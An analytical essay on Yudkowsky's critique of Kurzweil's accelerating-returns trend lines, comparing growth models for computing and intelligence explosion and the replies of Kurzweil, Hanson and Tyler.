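# Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil's accelerating-returns trend lines in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics"

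## What do Kurzweil's trend lines say, and what model lies behind them?

Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect machines to become far more intelligent than people, but they disagree about what we can infer from past trends about the period after those machines arrive. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, charts how much computing power a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900 and extends the chart to the middle of this century. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that human engineers produced all the past progress on the chart.

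Writing for MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" school, which holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. In its strong form, this view also holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. He placed himself in the "intelligence explosion" school, which expects a runaway feedback loop once technology can improve the minds that create it. The modest versions of these views support each other, but the strong versions conflict, because anyone who extends today's trend past smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099 assumes that smarter minds won't change its pace.

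### Moore's law and Kurzweil's wider curve

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, began as a remark about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of silicon and packaging, until too many chips come out defective. At any time, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and reported that it was doubling roughly every year, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He was extrapolating from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law, and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers then adopted the forecast as a target, so the trend is regular partly because engineers work to stay on it.

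In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure is broader than Moore's law, which covers only chips, the last of the five technologies on his chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a new one takes over. Kurzweil expected flat chips to level off by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them.

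Kurzweil plotted computing power per dollar on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and his points curved upward. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns, which says that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of growth also rises. He gives two causes: each generation of tools helps people build the next, and a technology that pays off attracts more money. He finds the same pattern in biological evolution, but he gives equations and dates only for computing.

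### The intelligence explosion

The rival idea is about intelligence and has no fixed schedule. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

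Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the one it designs can be more intelligent than itself. That machine can then design a still more intelligent one, and so on. Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. Kurzweil's chart plots calculations per dollar, which bears directly on speed and only indirectly on the quality of thinking.

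Good's argument establishes the direction of change but not its size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement in thinking ability results when a mind, or a population of minds, uses its existing ability to improve itself. The improvement might be more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. With k below one, the reaction dies away. In the cognitive version, k below one means that each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress gradually stops. A k slightly above one resembles the steady growth of the world economy, and a k far above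 one, with quick reinvestment, is Good's explosion. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as an illustration and says that he is not arguing by analogy.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes Good's thesis from a general economic speedup. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds and output doubles within months. Nothing in Hanson's model is smarter than a person, so it has no bearing on whether smarter minds would build still smarter ones.

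### The equations

Kurzweil set out his mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V stands for the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W stands for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The simplest version of the model has two equations, in which c₁ and c₂ are constants:

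V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The equation for V makes computing power proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil considers this conservative because the effects of innovations usually multiply. For example, a better type of circuit, a better processor layout and a better algorithm each multiply V by some factor greater than one.

The equation for dW/dt makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to computing power, because better computers are better tools for designing computers. As evidence that knowledge builds up in increments, Kurzweil cites the accumulation of algorithms and the view among some evolutionary psychologists that the brain evolved module by module. Strict proportionality is a much stronger claim. It means that a computer a thousand times as powerful produces new knowledge a thousand times as fast, and the appendix has no data on that.

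Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so it grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and so does computing power. The doubling time is constant, which gives an ordinary Moore's law, a straight line on the logarithmic chart.

To get the upward curve, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that society devotes to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

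N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computation at work, meaning the power of each dollar's worth of machine times the number of dollars. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

with W₀ now just a constant of scale. This is double exponential growth: exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially. It becomes very fast, but it never reaches infinity in finite time.

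Dividing dW/dt by W gives the proportional growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂N, which changes only with spending, N. Whenever spending doubles, the doubling time of knowledge halves. If spending is constant, the feedback loop between computers and knowledge produces growth at a steady proportional rate. Growth accelerates only because spending rises, and the model assumes that spending rises independently of knowledge and computing power.

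In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) asked why spending on computers, N, should grow independently of knowledge, W. If better technology enriches the economy that pays for computers, spending belongs inside the feedback loop. Kurzweil himself writes in the appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. If N rose in proportion to W, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg thinks any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, since feedback as weak as the logarithm of W keeps W finite at every date, a case Kurzweil reaches at the end of the appendix. Still, the double exponential depends on a choice about what to leave out of the loop.

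### The dates

For his forecasts Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it runs

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

He then compared S with an estimate of the brain. Reproducing what all the brain's regions do would take, he reckoned, about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion such brains, his figure for the human race, come to 10²⁶. The formula gives these values:

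| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 49 months | |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months | |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months | one human brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 10²¹ | 9 months | one human brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | 8 months | the whole human race for $1,000 |

Kurzweil's dates don't depend much on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He also considered simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection, which he estimated would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second. A thousandfold increase in the requirement delays the first landmark by less than nine years.

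The curve's doubling time shortens by about 1.2 percent a year in 1950, in 2023 and in 2049, so nothing changes at 2023. Kurzweil can fairly reply that 2023 is his date only for the hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with machines able to pass for human in conversation by 2029. But the curve doesn't bend at 2029 either, or at 2045, his date for the Singularity, when he expects a year's production of computers to exceed all of today's human intelligence a billion times over. Yudkowsky once asked him in person why the curve continued unchanged.

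The fit is also hard to reconcile with the causal model. The formula has the same shape as the solution of the equations, and matching the two term by term implies that spending on computation grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2 percent a year. The appendix puts actual spending at about a trillion dollars a year. At that growth rate, the world would have spent nearly $300 billion on computation in 1900, decades before the first electronic computer. Actual spending must have grown far faster, while the growth rate of computing power rose only about threefold. So extra money sped up progress much less than the equations require. The equations show how such a curve could arise, but the numbers in the forecast come from the speeds and prices of old machines.

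Since 2005, computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, whereas his formula implies about 220,000 times as much by 2023. The actual growth is still rapid and exponential, with a doubling roughly every sixteen months, and Kurzweil now describes the long-run chart as a "roughly straight line". His description no longer mentions the upward curvature that he found so striking in 2001 and that N was meant to explain.

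Figures from the research group Epoch AI support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought an average of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, a unit that gives high totals because it multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles. The best value among the chips in the data was Google's TPU v6e at Google's own cost, with 3.6 × 10¹⁵. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, and at that pace the average would reach 10¹⁶ around the end of 2030. A delay of seven or eight years is small for a forecast that spans fourteen orders of magnitude in its first century alone, but it is evidence against the claim that the growth rate keeps rising.

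### Where the researchers are in the model

Kurzweil did more than extrapolate from a chart. His equations contain a feedback loop from computing to research and back, and his prose goes further than the equations, describing what is essentially Good's loop. His 2001 essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists today, for whom "one year would be like a millennium", and who would use the time to make themselves more intelligent still.

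The equations, however, have no term for scientists. Knowledge grows in proportion to computation, so whatever the engineers contribute must be part of c₂, the constant that converts computation into knowledge. This was a tolerable simplification for the twentieth century, because the machines improved enormously while the brains of the people using them stayed much the same. A single constant could therefore represent what those people learned with the tools they had.

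Once machines do the research, V measures how fast the researchers think as well as measuring their tools, and N partly counts the researchers. Proportionality between knowledge and computation may be a more natural assumption then than in the period Kurzweil drew his data from, since computation would be doing the thinking. But there is no reason to expect c₂ to keep the value it had when computation only assisted people, and the strength of the loop was already doubtful, given how weakly growth responded to spending. Kurzweil's forecast depends on the loop having the right strength under human researchers and keeping it when machines replace them.

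## Why did Yudkowsky think the trend could not simply continue?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls raising his objection the first time he and Kurzweil were in the same room. Kurzweil's chart marked the points at which a $1,000 computer would equal one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains, all on the same Moore's law trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers into a period when minds would have a billion times as much computing power as a human brain.

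Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going by developing the technology it needed. Yudkowsky took this to mean that Kurzweil treated Moore's law as the primary fact and assumed superintelligence would develop in whatever way fit it. Kurzweil also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as machines' ability to solve problems, which would leave his dates unchanged.

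Yudkowsky warns against reading too much into these replies. He calls the Kurzweil in the story "Kurzweil2001", partly because Kurzweil was answering off the cuff and partly because Anders Sandberg had suggested that Kurzweil later changed his position. Yudkowsky also disagreed with the chart's assumption that AI arrives when hardware matches the brain, but he did not dispute it at the time.

The label is probably a year early. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a mailing-list post of 15 June 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) described asking Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". The post places the conversation at a recent gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The programme in Foresight Institute's *Special Interest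 Group (SIG) Meetings* (2002) lists an open discussion led by Kurzweil on the evening of 27 April 2002. The question differs slightly between the two accounts, so they may describe separate conversations, but Kurzweil's main answer is the same. His remark about rising difficulty appears only in the 2013 version.

Kurzweil said much the same in public that June, in an online discussion published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and called it "merely" the means by which technology would go on growing exponentially. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked why the Singularity then wouldn't come until the 2040s. Kurzweil replied that one machine able to pass for human wouldn't transform history at once, and that such machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with other technologies. This is a reasonable explanation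 for a delay after 2029, but it doesn't explain why chips should keep improving on the old schedule once the machines are numerous and far more capable than people.

### The difficulty curve

Yudkowsky starts from the point that chips improve because engineers invent things, build tools, run experiments and write design software, not because time passes. Behind Moore's law, then, there must be a difficulty curve, which is the amount of research each further improvement requires. Kurzweil's chart shows how quickly human engineers made those improvements, but not how much research each one required.

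Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that we can't tell from the data whether progress depends on calendar time or on the time researchers spend thinking. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so a calendar year has always meant a year of thought, and both hypotheses fit the record equally well. They make different predictions only when researchers think faster than people do. We then have to choose between them using what we know about the causes of progress, which favours thinking time. If progress does depend on thinking time, faster engineers should make the same advances in fewer calendar years, and progress should rise above the old trend.

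Kurzweil could keep the old trend by supposing that further progress gets harder just as fast as the engineers improve. Yudkowsky replies that humans had progressed at a steady pace, so the difficulty would have to start rising faster just when AIs took over the research. Nothing about transistors would explain that timing. The difficulty might well start rising faster at some later point, but the AIs would still quickly make the improvements that came before it.

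Yudkowsky illustrates the conclusion by imagining minds that run a million times as fast as ours. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each neural operation also gives off about a million times as much heat as the physical minimum. He infers that thought could physically be sped up a millionfold without exotic computers. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in 20.9 hours they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. If Kurzweil's trend continued, they would do about one and a half million years of thinking during each doubling of computer power.

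It is hard to believe they would need that long. But they would still have to build factories and test chips, and Yudkowsky applies the millionfold figure only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. If a tenth of the eighteen months goes to physical processes that can't be sped up, each doubling would still take at least 1.8 months, so progress would be at most ten times faster than today's, far short of a million. The example is therefore strong evidence that the pace would change, but it doesn't tell us much about the size of the change.

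### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky also offers some arithmetic, which he calls "fully naive". Suppose that human researchers double computer speed every 18 months, and that the researchers then move onto the computers they design. They take 18 months over the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of thinking takes them 9 months of calendar time, and the one after that takes 4.5. The total is

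18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

after which the formula gives infinite speed.

The sum treats the researchers' speed as fixed until each doubling is complete. In the continuous version they benefit from every improvement at once. Let t be calendar time and s the researchers' subjective time, both in months, and set human speed at 1. Computer speed is then e^(ks), where k = (ln 2)/18, so that it doubles with every 18 months of thought. Researchers running on these computers accumulate subjective time at the speed of the computers:

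ds/dt = e^(ks)

Starting from s = 0, the solution is

s = −(1/k) ln(1 − kt)

and computer speed is 1/(1 − kt). It reaches infinity when t = 1/k, which is about 26 months. The successive doublings take 13 months, 6.5 months, 3.25 months and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, in which doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's double exponential never does.

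The roboticist Hans Moravec had already worked out a similar model, which the 2013 report cites. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W, whereas Kurzweil's equations make V simply proportional to W. Moravec then compared three kinds of research, choosing units that remove the constants:

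| Who does the research | Growth of knowledge | Computer speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t | An ordinary Moore's law |
| Machines only | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t | Infinite at t = 0 |
| Humans and machines | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1) | Close to Moore's law at first, infinite at t = 0 |

The machines-only case is Yudkowsky's equation, with knowledge in place of subjective time. In the mixed case, which Moravec considered the most realistic, a trend line might give little warning. If the doubling time under human research is 18 months, machines contribute only 1 percent as much as humans ten years before the date when the curve reaches infinity, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. Machines contribute a third as much as humans three years before that date, and an equal amount 18 months before it.

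Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. He tried weaker assumptions and found that speed still became infinite with V = e^√W or V = W². With V = W, Kurzweil's simplest model, machine research produces ordinary exponential growth. Moravec placed the threshold somewhere between W and W², and any exponent above 1 makes speed infinite.

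Nobody can perform infinitely many computations, and Yudkowsky later rejected the sum as a literal forecast. He had stated it without that caveat in his early arguments with Hanson on a futurist mailing list.

 

In 1996 Hanson remarked there that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: extropians-digest* (1996) with a version of the sum that used two-year doublings and reached infinity after four years. In an essay, he called the sum a "pessimistic projection" because it left out any gain in the quality of thought. After Hanson criticised the essay, Yudkowsky conceded in *Re: Singularity* (1998) that the scenario was not plausible as it stood, and called it an illustration of positive feedback and a "least-case argument". Hanson objected in a second 1998 post that the scenario might be far too optimistic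 in other ways, so Yudkowsky would have to defend it before using it as a lower limit. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking readers to accept only the qualitative point that research should go much faster once researchers can speed up their own thinking.

### The growing research effort

The calculation assumes that human researchers produced Moore's law with constant effort, but Yudkowsky himself reports that Intel spent exponentially more researcher-hours and money on successive generations of chips. This flaw affects the qualitative point as well as the calculation.

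For example, suppose that each doubling of chip speed takes twice as much research as the last, and that the research workforce also doubles every 18 months. The chart would show speed doubling every 18 months, just as it would if the workforce and the difficulty had both stayed constant. If hiring then stopped and the researchers themselves ran on the chips they design, they would work twice as fast after each doubling. But the next doubling would take twice as much work, so speed would still double every 18 months.

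Kurzweil seems to have suggested this on the spot, and it requires no coincidence, because the difficulty was rising at that rate all along. Yudkowsky argues that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress. But that is true only if their effort was constant. An exponentially growing workforce can climb a much steeper curve at a steady pace.

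Hanson (1998) had noticed the problem fifteen years earlier. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he observed that the doubling time of computer hardware had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on it, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also doubted that having twice as many researchers the next year would double the pace.

Better tools raise the research input as well. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, objected to Yudkowsky's description of chip designers as "constant, unenhanced minds", because each chip runs the software that helps them design the next. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that this effect was small. He thought that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or the future might change the doubling time from 18 months to 19 or 17. A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments,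 estimating that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years ahead, although he assumed no speedup in manufacturing processes, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation.

Yudkowsky's argument still holds in a weaker form. According to him, Intel's chips doubled in power faster than its investment did, and he credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The difficulty of improving chips therefore rose more slowly than their speed. If research effort had doubled every three years, for instance, each doubling of speed would have taken about 1.4 times as much work as the last. Researchers running on their own chips would then need 18 months for the first doubling, 12.7 for the second, 9 for the third and so on, and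 their speed would reach infinity after about 61 months instead of 36. Progress still accelerates, but only because speed grows faster than research effort, and later researchers have tried to measure the ratio between these growth rates. Intel's budget is also an incomplete measure of effort, since universities and equipment makers help improve chips.

As another partial defence, Yudkowsky argues that adding people is a poor substitute for making them faster, so a hundred people working for one year can't match ten people working for ten. If he is right, the effective research input grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and the historical record is closer to the constant effort that his sum assumes.

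### The Lucas critique and the outside view

Yudkowsky connects his disagreement with Kurzweil to an argument in economics. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which economists observed while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. Policymakers seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. When the Federal Reserve tried this, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and changed their behaviour. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

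In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that an observed regularity may break when the behaviour that produced it changes, a point now called the Lucas critique. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists need microfoundations, the underlying causes from which the observed curve follows. Yudkowsky compares Moore's law to the Phillips curve. Moore's law held while human engineers did the research, and replacing them changes the process that produced it. But the Lucas critique isn't enough to predict which way the trend will move. For that Yudkowsky also needs the difficulty curve, which is uncertain.

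The opposing method is the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases and setting aside the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that people are bad at predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and that they do worse when they picture it in detail. They would do better to ask when they finished last year. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should trust the measured trend in chips over a story about what superintelligent engineers would do. Yudkowsky has an imaginary critic make this point by asking who has ever measured this "difficulty" and how many other invisible curves would give different answers.

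Hanson argued that because theories are easy to invent, we should test new ones on familiar matters, where we have plenty of data, before applying them to the distant future. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. That was a fair criticism in 2013, when Yudkowsky had no measurements of the difficulty curve and admitted that he could make only vague qualitative predictions.

But Hanson also took the outside view and reached a different conclusion from Kurzweil. He looked at the whole history of growth and counted about four times when much faster growth began: with animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these he predicted another jump, to an economy that doubles every week to every month. The outside view can therefore be used to predict either that the old curve will continue or that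 it will break. A commenter whom Yudkowsky cites grouped the Singularity with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

Yudkowsky concludes that the method fails when people can't agree on the reference class, the set of past cases to compare with. This year's shopping closely resembles last year's, but minds that redesign themselves don't closely resemble farming or the transistor. When everyone finds a different comparison obvious, he takes that as a sign that the new case is too unlike the past ones. He concedes that people also disagree about causes, but they can check a proposed cause against the evidence, and he sees no way to settle a dispute between two reference classes. He thinks Hanson's doubling times are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, though he adds that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspect argument.

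Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what AI would add. In Hanson's model, AI multiplies the number of human-level minds, while Yudkowsky expected larger gains from minds that were faster, bigger or better designed. He argued that omitting these gains would make Hanson's estimates too low. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that he had never called such effects negligible, and that every model has to leave out something important.

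### How much rests on Moore's law

Yudkowsky still saw some value in past trends. He lists a dozen or so and argues that no single law of growth covers them all. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in rating. But the evolution from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder over that period. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, yet he suspects science advances by about the same amount each year, mostly because social factors dilute the contribution of each new researcher.

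A good causal model has to fit all of these facts, including Moore's law, which rules out any model in which the growing effort of human engineers could not have produced exponential progress. Many models remain, and they make different predictions about what happens when the engineers are machines.

He also argued that better algorithms would matter more than faster chips, and remarked that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. An AI that can rewrite its own code has little reason to wait for a new chip factory. In his example, an investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the same year. In *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, a reply to a reader who had taken the folded-in Moore's law for a timetable, Yudkowsky (2001) called it "a metaphor,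 not a projection" and guessed that software improvements would take a human-level AI to superintelligence in a couple of weeks. By 2013 he was less definite, and allowed for anything from seconds to years. He kept the example of faster chips because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

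## How do Kurzweil and his defenders answer?

Kurzweil doesn't appear to have published a reply to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but he addressed the same question in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and again in 2024. The most direct reply to the report came in May 2013 from Tim Tyler, a blogger who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about Moore's law since 2008.

### Growth that reaches infinity

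Kurzweil had already considered equations like Yudkowsky's. Near the end of *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he supposes that knowledge, W, grows according to

dW/dt = W^a

If a is greater than 1, W reaches infinity in finite time. He also tries dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1. If C is e, this is the equation for researchers who run on the chips they design.

Kurzweil rejects all equations that predict infinite knowledge. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, and he says the trends so far match a double exponential.

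The first reason limits how far growth can go, but not how fast it gets there. In Yudkowsky's naive sum, computers become a million times faster after twenty doublings, which take just under 36 months. If physical limits stopped progress at that point, the millionfold gain would still have arrived in three years. Temporary obstacles also matter less than they seem to. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines chips stagnating for ten years until someone makes a breakthrough. Researchers running 64 times as fast as people would do the same ten years of thinking in less than two months.

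The second reason relies on data from human-led research, and the objection is that such data don't show what machine researchers would do. The data are also too weak to rule out a finite date. A hyperbola drawn through Kurzweil's fitted curve at 1900, 1950 and 2000 stays within a factor of two of it between those years, and machines of the same period differ from one another by more than that. Yet the hyperbola, which corresponds to an exponent a of only 1.04, reaches infinity in about 2039. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a companion to Moravec's equations, points out that an exponent so close to 1 only postpones the date. Computing power per dollar has since grown more slowly than either curve predicted, so neither is a good guide even to the human-led period.

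Kurzweil prefers an equation that falls just short of a finite date:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Kurzweil justifies the logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of users, n. Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the Internet doesn't become twice as useful to him when it doubles in size. He estimates that a network's value to each user grows with log n, so its total value grows with n log n.

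That is plausible for the Internet, but Kurzweil gives no evidence that pieces of knowledge help produce new knowledge in the same way that users benefit from a network. The equation does improve on his earlier model by producing accelerating growth without a separate assumption about rising spending. But in both models, the feedback is equally strong whether people or machines do the research. Ruling out infinite growth also does not answer Yudkowsky, whose argument only requires progress to become much faster than the old trend.

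### "Runaway AI" and the 2024 book

In chapter 5 of *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Runaway AI", Kurzweil considers the view that the first human-level AI would immediately begin improving itself, with each round taking less time than the last. He accepts the logic but disputes the timing. He argues that a hundred people from a shopping mall wouldn't get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even with the designs in front of them, and that making them think faster wouldn't immediately help. He thinks a hundred scientists and engineers would do much better.

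Kurzweil thinks a machine that can pass for human in conversation will be more like the shoppers. It will still have to acquire technical skills and knowledge, so he expects a period of consolidation after 2029 and puts the enormous expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

This is a good argument against an explosion on the day a machine passes a conversation test. But like his answer in the 2002 online discussion, it explains only why there would be a delay. It doesn't explain why the delay should last about fifteen years or why the old curve should continue afterwards. Kurzweil's curve doesn't bend when much faster researchers arrive, although he agrees that a machine equivalent to a million fast engineers would bring rapid acceleration. In a passage quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, his thousand enhanced scientists make a century of progress in an hour.

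Kurzweil thinks a smooth curve can have sudden consequences. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he gives the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve looked the same on a logarithmic chart, but the effect on the world was far greater. However, people expanded the network in both periods, so we can't tell from the example what happens to the curve when the builders themselves get faster.

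In a 2010 overview of singularity models, Sandberg suggested that Kurzweil later changed his position. Yudkowsky cites this suggestion but doesn't explain what the change was. Kurzweil's 2005 book doesn't obviously contain it, because the thousand fast scientists were already in his 2001 essay and he kept the smooth curve in the book.

Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he writes that an AI able to improve its own programming would create a positive feedback loop, and cites Good's intelligence explosion. Since computers work much faster than people, he expects astonishing rates of progress once AI development no longer involves humans. He reports that Yudkowsky thinks takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, is likely to take minutes to months, while Hanson expects years or longer. Kurzweil places himself between them because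 he thinks hardware, resources and the need for real-world data will limit the speed.

This concedes Yudkowsky's main point, that progress speeds up when machines replace human researchers. The remaining disagreement is about how much it speeds up, and Yudkowsky also accepted that some thinking has to wait on the outside world. But Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045. If a takeoff lasting months or a few years began soon after 2029, it would be over long before 2045. He could explain the gap by supposing that AI will need most of the 2030s to learn to do research without people, but the curve should still bend when it does.

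### Were machines always in the loop?

A better defence is that the trend already includes the feedback. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil describes evolution as a process in which each stage uses the methods that the previous stage produced. Evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create better technology.

Tyler applied this idea to Yudkowsky's report in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), arguing that engineers never produced Moore's law unaided. Their genes may have stayed the same for a century, but their education, software and computers improved enormously. He attributed the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, to improvements in culture. Tyler therefore thought it far too crude to divide history into a period of human progress and a later period of machine progress.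 He wrote that civilisation is already a partnership of people and machines, and that machines are doing a growing share of the work.

If computers were speeding up research all along, Kurzweil's curve already reflects that feedback, and faster computers alone are no reason to expect a break from the trend. Kurzweil's equations also include this feedback, since they treat computing power as an input to knowledge.

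Yudkowsky had answered Tyler in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compares chip engineers who use computers to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 of interest each year. The man uses his earnings to raise his earnings, but only slightly, and the gain doesn't compound. If he reinvested the interest, his money would grow exponentially. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky suggests giving the system a windfall and seeing how much faster it grows. Researchers who run on their own chips would work 64 times as fast if given chips from six doublings ahead. He thinks human engineers with the same chips on their desks would gain very little.

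Yudkowsky made the argument more generally the same month, writing that "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not". Humans have invented farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to redesign the brain processes they think with. An AI could rewrite the equivalent processes in itself. Hanson replied that earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, so the question was how closely they resembled an AI rewriting itself.

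A reader of Tyler's 2013 post asked him to show how his point would change the equations, and he didn't. The equations can include his point with one extra number. Suppose that when computers become twice as powerful, human researchers get 2^m times as much done. If m is 0, better computers don't help them, and if m is 1, research speeds up in proportion to computing power.

Now suppose that the number of researchers stayed constant while computer speed doubled at a steady pace. Each doubling must then have required 2^m times as much work as the one before. If the researchers themselves run on the chips, each doubling makes both them and their tools twice as fast. Research as a whole then runs only twice as fast, because an engineer who thinks twice as fast experiences the same wait for a simulation that runs twice as fast. Yudkowsky leaves this out of his sum. He assumes that sped-up engineers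 would make as much progress per year of thought as human engineers did, even though the human engineers' computers kept getting faster relative to their brains.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(m−1) times as long as the last. Kurzweil's formula has about 21 doublings between 2029 and 2045, the first taking about ten months. If the researchers moved onto the chips in 2029, those 21 doublings would take:

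| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 21 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 34 months |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 17.5 years |

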